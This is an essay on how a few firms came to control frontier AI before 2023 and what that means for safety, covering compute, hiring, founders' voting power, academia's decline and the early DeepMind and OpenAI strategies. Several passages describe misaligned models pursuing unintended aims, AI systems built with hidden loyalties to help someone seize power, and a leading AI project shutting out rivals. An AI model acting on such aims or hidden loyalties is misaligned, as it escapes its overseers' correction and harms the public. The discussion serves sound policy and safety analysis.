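# How a few companies came to control frontier AI before 2023, and what that meant for safety

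## What was concentrated by the end of 2022, and why it is a safety question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2010, university groups still did much of the leading work in AI. By the end of 2022, companies built nearly all of the largest models, and a few companies led the field. These were Google and DeepMind (both owned by Alphabet), OpenAI (which worked closely with Microsoft), and Meta (which owns Facebook). Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, was catching up. Some Chinese companies, including Baidu, had also trained very large models.

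People who study AI risk care about this concentration for two reasons. A model may turn out *misaligned*, meaning it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, and safety then depends heavily on whether the few people in charge notice and hold it back. Or a model may do exactly what its owners want, and then it matters who they are and whether anyone can overrule them.

### How developers train a large model

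A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and a large language model has many billions of them. Developers set the weights by training the network rather than writing them by hand. During training, the network predicts part of the data (for a language model, usually the next word of a text), and an algorithm compares the prediction with the right answer and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples.

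The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, describes two main stages of the work. Pre-training gives the network broad knowledge by training it on enormous amounts of text, images or sound. For a leading model today, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model for use. Developers show it chosen examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, often based on human judgements. They alternate this with tests until the model meets their specification.

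Much of the safety problem arises in that last step. The developer decides what to reward, writes the specification and runs the tests. Training sets the weights automatically, so even the developer's own engineers cannot simply read from them what goals the model has learned. The company then chooses how to release the model. It can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access over the internet, or publish them so that others can run and change the model.

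*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A computer doing a trillion operations a second would need more than 600,000 years to do that many. Developers finish in months by running many chips at once, at a price most universities could not afford.

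Training compute is a fair rough guide to which models were at the frontier in this period, because most improvement up to then came from training larger models on more data with more computing power. It has since become a poorer guide because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use.

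### The firms at the frontier

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), by three researchers at Epoch, a group that tracks trends in AI, is the best attempt to measure who led. Part of the study is based on the ten largest language models with public documentation as of June 2023. Eight of them date from before the end of 2022, and these eight are a reasonable inventory of what each firm had built.

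Google had PaLM (540 billion parameters). DeepMind had Gopher (280 billion), the smaller Chinchilla (70 billion) and AlphaCode, which writes programs for coding contests. Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia had together trained Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion), and Meta had OPT-175B. The other two were Chinese models, ERNIE 3.0 Titan from Baidu and Yuan 1.0 from the server maker Inspur.

OpenAI is missing from the list, although it built GPT-3 in 2020 and launched ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, in November 2022. Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 because the companies had published too little about how they made them. Anthropic had no public product at the end of 2022. Its 2023 model, Claude 2, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a fifth of GPT-4's estimated total.

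The study compares companies by their research papers and citations, the size of their largest training runs, and how often developers of large language models adopted techniques that each company invented. The papers date from 2010 to mid-2023, and the citation counts cover the year of publication and the next three years.

| Company | Papers on AI | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 |
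| Google (without DeepMind) | 10,094 | 43 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 |
| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 |

Google and Microsoft have the most citations in total, but OpenAI, which has the fewest papers of any company in the study, has the most citations per paper among these six.

Google's labs led in training compute for much of the 2010s, and OpenAI later took the record with GPT-4. The compute used in Google's largest announced training run grew about ten-million-fold in eleven years. OpenAI and Meta each increased theirs about a million-fold in six years, compared with roughly four-thousand-fold for notable AI systems in general. Meta never caught up with the frontier, and its smallest gap, in May 2022, was about sixfold.

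The adoption counts are the shakiest part of the evidence. Cottier and colleagues took 26 techniques that originated at companies and checked which of the ten large models used each one. They counted 55 adoptions of Google's inventions, 19 of OpenAI's and 13 of Meta's. Google's inventions include the Transformer, the network design used in nearly all large language models. Only one of the ten models was Google's own, and it can account for at most 14 of the 55 adoptions, so most were by other labs. All 19 adoptions of OpenAI's inventions were by other labs, since the sample included no OpenAI model. Leading firms were evidently building on each other's published ideas, so "control" is a slightly odd word for this part of the picture. But a rival also needed computing power, which it could not copy from a paper.

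The three researchers conclude that Google, OpenAI and Meta stood out across all their measures, but they acknowledge weaknesses in the method. Their choice of techniques was "somewhat arbitrary", and dropping just one, the use of prompts to teach a model a task on the spot, would put Meta ahead of OpenAI. They had to correct the OpenAI publication data by hand. Much Chinese work appears outside the venues they searched, so the low scores for Chinese firms may understate what those firms could do. The method also cannot detect undisclosed training runs. I would not put much weight on the exact order, but these problems do not overturn the broad result that a small group of companies, most of them American, trained the largest models and invented most of the company-made techniques used in them.

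### Firms, people and suppliers

Within Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold special shares that give them control. Shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint its chief executive, so whoever holds most of the votes has the final say. The founders' Class B shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary Class A shares carry one. Alphabet also has Class C shares, which carry no votes.

Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that on 1 April 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, chairman and chief executive, controlled about 342 million of Meta's 2.54 billion shares, or 13.5 percent. Nearly all of his were Class B shares, which carry ten votes each against one for Class A, so he held about 3.42 billion of 5.62 billion votes, or 60.8 percent. At that ratio, a founder who owns all the Class B stock keeps a majority of the votes until his holding falls to one eleventh of the company's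 shares.

At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin can together outvote all other shareholders, but neither can do so alone. Page had 27.4 percent of the votes and Brin 25.3 percent on 6 April 2026, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Both sit on the board, but neither is chief executive.

Meta's board defends the arrangement by saying that it lets management think about the long term and by pointing to the board's own independent oversight. Other shareholders seem unpersuaded. A proposal against the two share classes failed at the 2026 annual meeting, as did the other proposals from outside investors covered in Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI*. In *Meta AGM Results*, the commentator corpgov recounted the vote after removing about 3.42 billion "against" votes, a figure that matches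 Zuckerberg's holding. Of the remaining votes, 85.2 percent backed the proposal, so founder control overrode the other shareholders on who should hold power at Meta. But it made no difference to the result on a request for a report on how Meta oversees the data it uses for AI, which got only 32.9 percent on the same reckoning.

Super-voting shares remove one check, but courts, regulators, and employees who can leave still provide others. Only some firms have such shares. In 2022 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, so a few people had the final say there too.

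Control can also be concentrated further up the supply chain. Large training runs need graphics processing units, like those Nvidia sells, or something like Google's own tensor processing units. Some developers rent the machines they train on, while others own them. Google owns its machines and also rents out computing power to customers. OpenAI depended on Microsoft, and Cottier and colleagues credit their 2019 partnership with helping OpenAI scale up so fast. A supplier in that position can influence who trains a frontier model without training one itself. Governments can use the same bottleneck, since pre-training is particularly sensitive to policies on access to computing resources, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

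These forms of concentration can occur separately. If twenty developers all rented computing power from the same two cloud companies, there would be many developers but few suppliers. One man controls Meta, even though the company has several competitors.

### The two safety questions

The argument that concentration makes someone more likely to build and release a misaligned system starts from how little outsiders can see. If three or four companies train the leading models, a few competing management teams decide which tests to run and what result is good enough. A mistake that a wider community might catch can pass unnoticed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, and least of all about systems that companies use only internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding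 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes much the same point from a developer's side when it introduces its proposal for new public metrics: "Today, the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs."

A hundred small developers could be just as secretive as a few large ones, however, and a regulator would find them harder to inspect. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that the leading firms' size or rivalry makes them less careful or harder to inspect than many smaller developers would be. That is a claim about incentives, which counting firms cannot settle.

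The other question is whether concentration lets a few people use a *working* system without answering to anyone. Better alignment would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because an owner seeking power would want a system that reliably obeys. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines the extreme case, in which someone uses AI to seize power. Today, anyone attempting this needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. AI systems able to replace soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle if they were loyal to a single leader.

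Forethought, a research organisation, also warns that developers could build hard-to-detect secret loyalties into AI systems, and that a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. It lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt a coup. The argument concerns systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, which no model came close to doing in 2022. The argument is relevant to 2022 because that year's ownership and voting arrangements could still be in place when such systems arrive. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' voting majorities have lasted so far.

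Concentration can also reduce risk, because fewer developers have to agree on a precaution. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them do is about 73 percent with three developers and about 12 percent with twenty. These figures are only an illustration, since real companies watch each other and their choices are not independent. Still, a smaller group can more easily reach an agreement and notice when someone breaks it.

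In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of his company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. He proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and that they commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic within weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published his own company's curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Two scientists could start this discussion in public because so few companies had a curve to show. Under Pachocki's proposal, though, each company would adopt the limits individually, so its commitment would last only as long as the people who control the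 company wanted to keep it.

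## 2010 to 2022: AI research moves from universities to companies

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, won the leading image recognition contest with a neural network now known as AlexNet. They trained it on a home computer, and soon afterwards all three went to work for Google. Over the next ten years many other researchers also moved from universities to companies, and the largest models came to need far more computing power than a home computer could provide.

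### AlexNet and the auction for its authors

The contest used ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li had assembled with the help of online gig workers. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million of these photographs and then had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each picture and scored an error if none was right. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reported that AlexNet won with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. That figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network reached 18.2 percent, which would also have won.

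AlexNet, a neural network, learned from examples, whereas most computer vision researchers had believed that people needed to design vision systems by hand, using detailed knowledge of the task. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a short history from the Computer History Museum, reports that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards.

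Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer with two Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) in his bedroom at his parents' house, and a training run took five to six days. The three researchers wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the chips' memory and by how long they were willing to train it. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". A company with enough money could buy more chips instead of waiting.

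According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article, Baidu made the first offer, of $12 million for all three. Hinton turned it down, took advice from lawyers and organised an auction. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then a young startup, took part. DeepMind soon dropped out. Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and left again. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, or nearly $15 million per researcher. The three could have got more, but they stopped the auction there because they wanted to work for Google.

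Google also came to own AlexNet's original code. The paper was public, and the team had already published its software for running networks on GPUs. But when Hsu asked in 2020 to release the 2012 source code, the museum and Google took five years to agree on terms.

### What companies could offer researchers

By early 2016, a good researcher could earn several times what OpenAI, a nonprofit founded two months earlier, had planned to pay. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, gave the figures in an email on 21 February 2016 to Elon Musk, another co-founder, who had promised to cover any shortfall in OpenAI's funding. The email is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which come largely from a later court case.

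| Employer | Annual pay or offer that Brockman reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, founding team | $275,000 salary, plus a small stake in the startup incubator Y Combinator |
| OpenAI, new staff | $175,000 salary, plus a bonus of about $125,000 that depended on performance |
| DeepMind | $250,000 in total, offered to one researcher |
| Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock, paid to one researcher |
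| Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock, paid to one researcher; about $1.25 million offered verbally to another |
| Apple | $550,000 in cash, and presumably stock as well |

OpenAI first offered its founding team salaries of $175,000. On the day it launched, Sam Altman, another founder, told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the team. The next day, OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000 and asked the staff to promise to ignore other offers. In February, Brockman asked Musk whether to hold firm with two candidates. Musk told him to offer more: "Whatever it takes to bring on ace talent is fine by me."

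Brockman's figures for other firms were second-hand, and one came from a conversation, with no letter to confirm it. They also concern a few of the most sought-after people in the field, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary AI graduate earned. OpenAI recruited people who could have made more elsewhere. One candidate said money was not his main concern, although he wanted to be sure he could buy a house in the San Francisco area.

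Companies could also offer researchers resources that a university could not match by raising salaries. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) points to the engineers who keep large clusters of chips running. Splitting one model across many processors takes specialist skill, and when hardware fails during training, someone often has to fix it by hand. PhD students usually work alone or in small teams without such staff. Several leading corporate labs belonged to companies that rent out computing power, so their researchers could use it free or at a discount. Companies such as Google and Facebook also had large private datasets from their own services and could put a researcher's work into products that huge numbers of people used.

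In February 2016, Sutskever, who had left Google for OpenAI, told Musk that large computing clusters were well worth having but played "a less important role" than the ideas of top researchers. That view helps explain why the early competition was mostly over hiring.

Companies hired many more people than a few well-known researchers. In 2004, about 21 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70 percent did. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2021) counted 211 professors who fully or partially left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 started companies. Some kept a university post, as Yann LeCun did at New York University while working for Facebook.

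Gofman and Jin also studied how the departures affected students, using data on 504 AI startup founders who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018. When more tenured AI professors had left a university four to six years before a class graduated, fewer members of that class founded AI companies. A rise of one standard deviation in departures was associated with nearly 5 percent fewer founders and about 20 percent less early funding for their companies. Departures in the last three years before graduation had no clear effect, perhaps because students had already learned from the professors.

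The two economists tested several other explanations. The affected universities attracted as many winners of prestigious PhD fellowships as before, which suggests that the best students had not started going elsewhere. Local economic decline is an unlikely cause, since 87 percent of the founders set up in a different city from their university. A general problem at the university should have hurt other kinds of software startup too, and it did not. I find their preferred explanation, that students lost access to expert knowledge, fairly convincing. It applies less directly to frontier AI, since the sample includes companies working on things like robotics and face recognition, and few of the companies were ever likely to challenge Google. But a firm that hires a professor may also make it a little harder for future competitors to appear.

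### Who published at the main conferences

Computer scientists usually announce important work at conferences, so the list of accepted papers is a good record of who is active. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) covers 171,394 papers from 57 leading conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were about AI, and 47 were about other parts of computer science.

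The study estimated how AlexNet's success changed the mix of authors at AI conferences. To do this, it compared the number of papers each group published with the number it would probably have published if deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had not taken off in 2012. The study projected the second number using a technique called *generalized synthetic control*, which finds the combination of trends at the 47 other conferences that best reproduces the AI conferences' record before 2012, then extends that combination to 2019. The difference between the actual and projected numbers is the estimated effect.

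| Group | Estimated change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (too uncertain to tell from zero) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (too uncertain to tell from zero) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

A shortfall of 14 is large, because universities ranked 201 to 300 published an average of 20 papers per conference per year across the whole dataset. The calculation adjusts for how many papers each conference had, so the shortfall is relative to what one would expect at a conference of that size. These universities may not have published fewer papers than before.

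Companies mostly gained ground by working with universities. The number of joint papers rose by about 41 per conference each year, while the number written only by company staff rose by about eight. Companies worked mainly with famous universities, and the increase in joint papers with the top 50 was about six times the increase with those ranked 301 to 500. It is therefore a bit misleading to say that industry replaced academia in this period, because the top universities did very well while lower-ranked ones lost out to both them and the companies.

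As a check, Ahmed and Wahed applied their method to software engineering conferences, which deep learning had barely touched in 2012, and found no effect. They also found no effect when they ran the analysis as if the breakthrough had come in 2009. The loss for universities ranked 201 to 300 held up under a different ranking and a different way of sharing credit among co-authors. The loss for those ranked 301 to 500 is less certain because, with the other ranking, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

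### Who trained the largest models

The shift to companies is much sharper for large models than for papers. Besiroglu and colleagues used a database of about 650 notable machine learning models, meaning models that were heavily cited, improved on the best existing result or had historical importance. They left out models that were notable only for having many users, since including them would have favoured companies with many customers. They called a model large if its training compute was in the top quarter for models from the same period.

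Academic labs produced about 65 percent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent by the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers produced around 81 percent in 2022. That year developers released 23 models with more than a billion parameters, of which 16 came from companies alone and one from universities alone.

Companies' share is even larger among the ten largest models by number of parameters, rising from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021, averaged over three years. This is compatible with the 81 percent, because the ten largest models are a much smaller group than the top quarter and industry's lead grew with size. Parameters and training compute also rank models somewhat differently, since a developer can train a small model for a long time. The 81 percent also excludes every team with a university partner, and such teams have built about a fifth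 of large models since 2012. If they are included, companies built or helped build nearly all the large models of 2022.

Whether a model counts as a company project or a joint one depends on convention. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) explains that Epoch AI calls a model a collaboration only if at least 30 percent of its authors come from universities and at least 30 percent from companies. Under that rule, a model with one university author in five would presumably count as a company's own.

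The newest figures suggest that the shift has lasted. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses Epoch's data and attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6 percent) to industry. Five were joint projects, one came from a university and two came from other organisations. These counts include notable models of every size, so they are not directly comparable with either series for large models.

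Industry's measured share of models can also change sharply from year to year. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), put it at nearly 90 percent in 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023. I doubt the field changed that much in a year. Epoch's staff choose the models by hand and keep adding old ones, so some of the jump may come from changes in the dataset. The same edition found that academia still led in highly cited research.

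### Did the need for computing power cause the shift?

Ahmed and Wahed think that access to chips partly explains why companies published more AI papers, and they call the result a "compute divide". Their method provides good evidence that something changed at AI conferences after 2012 that did not change in the rest of computer science, but it cannot show that the cause was access to chips. Companies were also hiring professors, collecting data and finding profitable uses for AI in those years, and any of these would have produced more company papers.

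The timing fits Ahmed and Wahed's explanation fairly well. The effect on large technology companies was small until 2014 and grew much faster from 2016, when researchers began to train on far more hardware. By 2019 it was about 180 extra papers per conference. But years of steady hiring could produce a similar curve. Ahmed and Wahed also compared the wording of papers and found that large technology companies wrote more about deep learning than universities did. This comparison doesn't explain why universities wrote less about it.

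Besiroglu and colleagues studied about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 and found that purely academic teams wrote a smaller share of the papers in subjects where abstracts used more words about large-scale computing, such as "GPU" and "billion". A 10 percent rise in such words was associated with a 1.73 percent fall in that share. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76 percent. Rising costs may have driven academics out. Alternatively, companies may have entered a subject for commercial reasons and brought their computers with them, and the subject may have come to need large machines as a result.

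Papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, provide more direct evidence, because researchers reported the hardware they used. Groups with company authors had hardware about five times as powerful as groups without them, and around 30 percent of the company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. The gap was greatest for the most demanding projects, though some company teams had no more computing power than a typical university group. Besiroglu and colleagues say the comparison covers 2,333 papers, but their description of the method mentions a random sample of only 519, so the fivefold figure is somewhat uncertain.

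Academics' own choices also played some part. Some would have avoided large models even with free access to the chips, because a university researcher gets little credit for making a well-understood method work slightly better at ten times the size. A company can make a lot of money from the same small improvement.

Organisations other than companies could build large models if someone paid for the computers, and in China the state paid for some of them. Chinese research organisations built a notable fraction of the large models that came from outside industry. Besiroglu and colleagues single out the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-sponsored lab, for the funding and computing power it provided. In the United States, most of the money came from companies. Non-defence agencies there allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies around the world spent more than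 $340 billion.

American public supercomputers occasionally contributed. An academic team used those at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to train ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. It was the largest academically led model of its kind that Besiroglu and colleagues found, but training it took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the largest industry model.

I think the growing need for computing power explains why ordinary university groups fell behind on large models, and the level of public funding explains why companies rather than public labs took their place. The Chinese exception is less reassuring about accountability, though, because a government lab can keep frontier research out of companies' control and still be closed to outside critics.

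### Narrower research and fewer outside checks

If companies study different things from universities, moving talent and money to companies will change what the whole field learns. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tested this on AI papers from a large online archive. They used a program to group the papers into topics by vocabulary, then measured how evenly the research was spread across those topics.

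AI research stopped becoming more varied during this period. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research but more influential. Company researchers focused on the kinds of deep learning that need a lot of data and computing power. They did relatively little work on other methods, on the ethical and social effects of AI, or on applications in areas such as health.

The companies' narrow focus on deep learning was not necessarily a mistake, since the method went on to produce the most capable AI systems. But Klinger and colleagues worry that a field can commit itself to a method before anyone understands its faults, and then find that nobody has developed an alternative. They had already listed several faults in deep learning, including unreliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Each researcher has good reason to work on the dominant method, where the tools, funding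 and readers are, even if everyone would benefit from a few people trying something else. Universities are better placed than companies to fund those few.

The more pressing safety concern is who can check the models that companies build. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that university researchers, especially those with tenure, can criticise a technology without endangering their employer's business. They also have more reason to publish their findings than companies, which may fear for their reputation or trade secrets. Companies do have an incentive to find faults in their products, and they can see how a system behaves with real users, which outsiders usually cannot. But customers and regulators understand the risks of AI poorly, so a company that tests too little may not lose business, and it can gain more by releasing first than by testing thoroughly.

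Some evidence suggests that company researchers share less than academics. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced a new model and found that 73 percent had released their code. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the chance of release was about 81 percent for a team with only academic authors and about 49 percent for a team with only company authors. The sample is small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and code for a conference paper is much less sensitive than a frontier model. Still, one would expect companies to share less, and openness has since become rarer at the top of the field. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

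Outsiders can still do a lot with a model that a company publishes. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. In 2021, 65 papers, about 3 percent of the conference, tested or modified a model that most of their authors could not have afforded to develop. The loss of scrutiny that Besiroglu and colleagues predict therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to release. Companies also influence what outsiders study, since academics tend to work on the models they can get.

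In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Krizhevsky needed only two GPUs to win the ImageNet competition in 2012. Public funding can restore some of academics' independence from companies. The US government set up a pilot of a shared national computing resource for AI, which supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version.

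Besiroglu and colleagues would prioritize work on such machines that companies are likely to neglect, including research on how large models work and how they fail. That could make outside researchers much more useful as critics of published models, but they would still need a company's permission to study a model it keeps to itself.

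## 2014 to 2016: One careful project or a rival to Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The founders had started the company four years earlier to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or outperforms humans at most tasks. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, hoped the best researchers would work together on a single project, which could be careful because nobody else would be close behind. Elon Musk and Sam Altman were more worried about Google building AGI alone, and in December 2015 they launched OpenAI as a rival.

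OpenAI's founders also said they would share their work with everyone. Within a week, this started a separate argument about whether openness would spread power or help careless people build something dangerous.

### The hope for a single project

Hassabis imagined a group of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Sebastian Mallaby describes this in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 history of DeepMind, and *Book review: The Infinity Machine* quotes the passage. Hassabis had in mind the Manhattan Project's secret camp in New Mexico and the space station in the *Ender* science fiction novels, whose hero he identified with. By Mallaby's account, the idea came up in conversation now and then, more as a hope than a plan.

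In a 2026 interview with Cleo Abram (transcript from Versolexis), Hassabis said he would have liked "a kind of CERN-like effort", referring to the European physics laboratory funded by a group of governments. Scientists would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next, even if that delayed AGI by ten or twenty years. Meanwhile, people would have benefited from specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He was describing in hindsight something that never happened, so the interview is better evidence of his reasons than of what he intended in 2014.

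Neither account sets the argument out formally, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Making AGI safe takes extra time, and some of the work can only start when the system is nearly finished.
2. A developer with a close rival cannot take that time without losing its lead.
3. If the best researchers all worked on one project, it would have no close rival.
4. The people in charge would spend the time on safety and use the finished system for everyone's benefit.

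In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave an example that fits the first two. In it, a team needs six more months to design and test its controls after the rest of its AI works. If a less careful team is three months behind, the leaders can do the safety work only by letting that team overtake them. With a one-year lead, they could do it and still finish first.

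Mallaby calls Hassabis's idea the "singleton" scenario, a term Bostrom uses for something larger. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a powerful enough AI would all count. All of them can solve problems of global coordination, such as stopping an arms race.

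A research project could turn into a singleton if it built AGI so far ahead of everyone else that it could stop them from catching up. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), mentions that a race could end the same way, with the winner shutting out the losers. So someone could favour a single project and still oppose a singleton, for example by proposing that several governments control the project and that each be able to withdraw.

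In the book Bostrom argued that developers in a close race may all sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. He thought collaboration would slow progress and let them share ideas about safety. He wanted it to start early, before anyone knew who stood to gain most, but recognised that few people would think it important so soon. For the time being he proposed a "common good principle", that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

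Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted that the case was so clear. In comments included in the reading guide, he pointed out that a highly secretive international project makes much less sense if building AI is "a long and incremental slog". He also thought safety and capability might support each other, since customers may prefer careful companies and an AI that works closely with people has to be reliable to be useful. Up to 2022, progress did come in many steps at several labs, roughly the situation Brundage had in mind.

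The third premise was already doubtful by 2014. Microsoft and Baidu had bid against Google in 2012 to hire Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, who built AlexNet, and Facebook offered more than Google for DeepMind. A single project would have required these companies to give up their own research or hand it to someone else, and none had much reason to do so.

But if they had, the fourth premise would have mattered more than the others, because nobody could have corrected the project if it went wrong. Bostrom made the equivalent point about singletons in 2005. When one country adopts a ruinous policy, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and its reformers can point to places that do better. None of this works in a bad singleton, and it would work badly in a field with a single lab. An engineer who thought the tests were inadequate would have no competitor to join,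 and the project would have hired nearly everyone qualified to check its work from outside.

Good oversight could reduce the problem, but the comparison with CERN is imperfect here. Governments oversee CERN, while DeepMind belonged to Google, and its founders later spent years trying to limit Google's control. If all the best researchers had joined DeepMind in 2014, they would have been working on one company's project, with only the safeguards Google agreed to.

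Hassabis now sees some advantages in the competition that took place instead. He told Abram that the public gets used to AI gradually, and that millions of users find faults that a company's own testers miss. By April 2026 he was describing DeepMind to Fortune (2026) as "only one actor", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese labs, and calling for international cooperation on safety. That cooperation would require agreements between rivals, which is much harder than working without rivals.

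### The case for someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who ran Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

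This was close to Hassabis's idea. Both men wanted to bring the best people together, and both thought of the Manhattan Project. They differed mainly over who would own the result.

The email, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, makes an incomplete argument. Even if AGI is inevitable, it does not follow that Google is a worse owner than anyone else, or that a second project would make the outcome safer. Those conclusions also require assuming that Google would otherwise win and keep the power for itself, that the new lab could keep up and would behave better, and that the extra competition would do less harm than Google's lead.

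Altman gave more detail on 24 June. The project would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and thought it was the safest. He wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement". The researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, so that money would not bias their judgement.

Altman then proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The technology would be used for the good of the world, and where it was not obvious how to do that, these five rich, unelected men would decide. Musk replied, "Agree on all". By November the plan was for a board of Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, and the three would choose two outsiders to join them. The bylaws would require the board's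 consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

Three days before the launch, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the founding statement's opening. Musk wrote that the aim was to spread AI as broadly as possible so that its power "is not overly concentrated" and it develops towards the future that humanity as a whole wants. Altman's shorter, blunter version said that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". The published statement was worded more positively and said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

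All three versions are close in spirit to Bostrom's common good principle, which Hassabis could also have accepted. The principle doesn't specify who should build AI. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, so the wording is partly a recruiting pitch. In April 2016, replying to a request for comment from The New York Times, Musk again said that he and the others had created OpenAI to keep control of AI away from "any one company or person".

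In private, Musk was afraid of DeepMind. He wrote to his co-founders in February 2016 that its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. A few days later he said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That phrase is Musk's own hostile summary of the hope for a single project.

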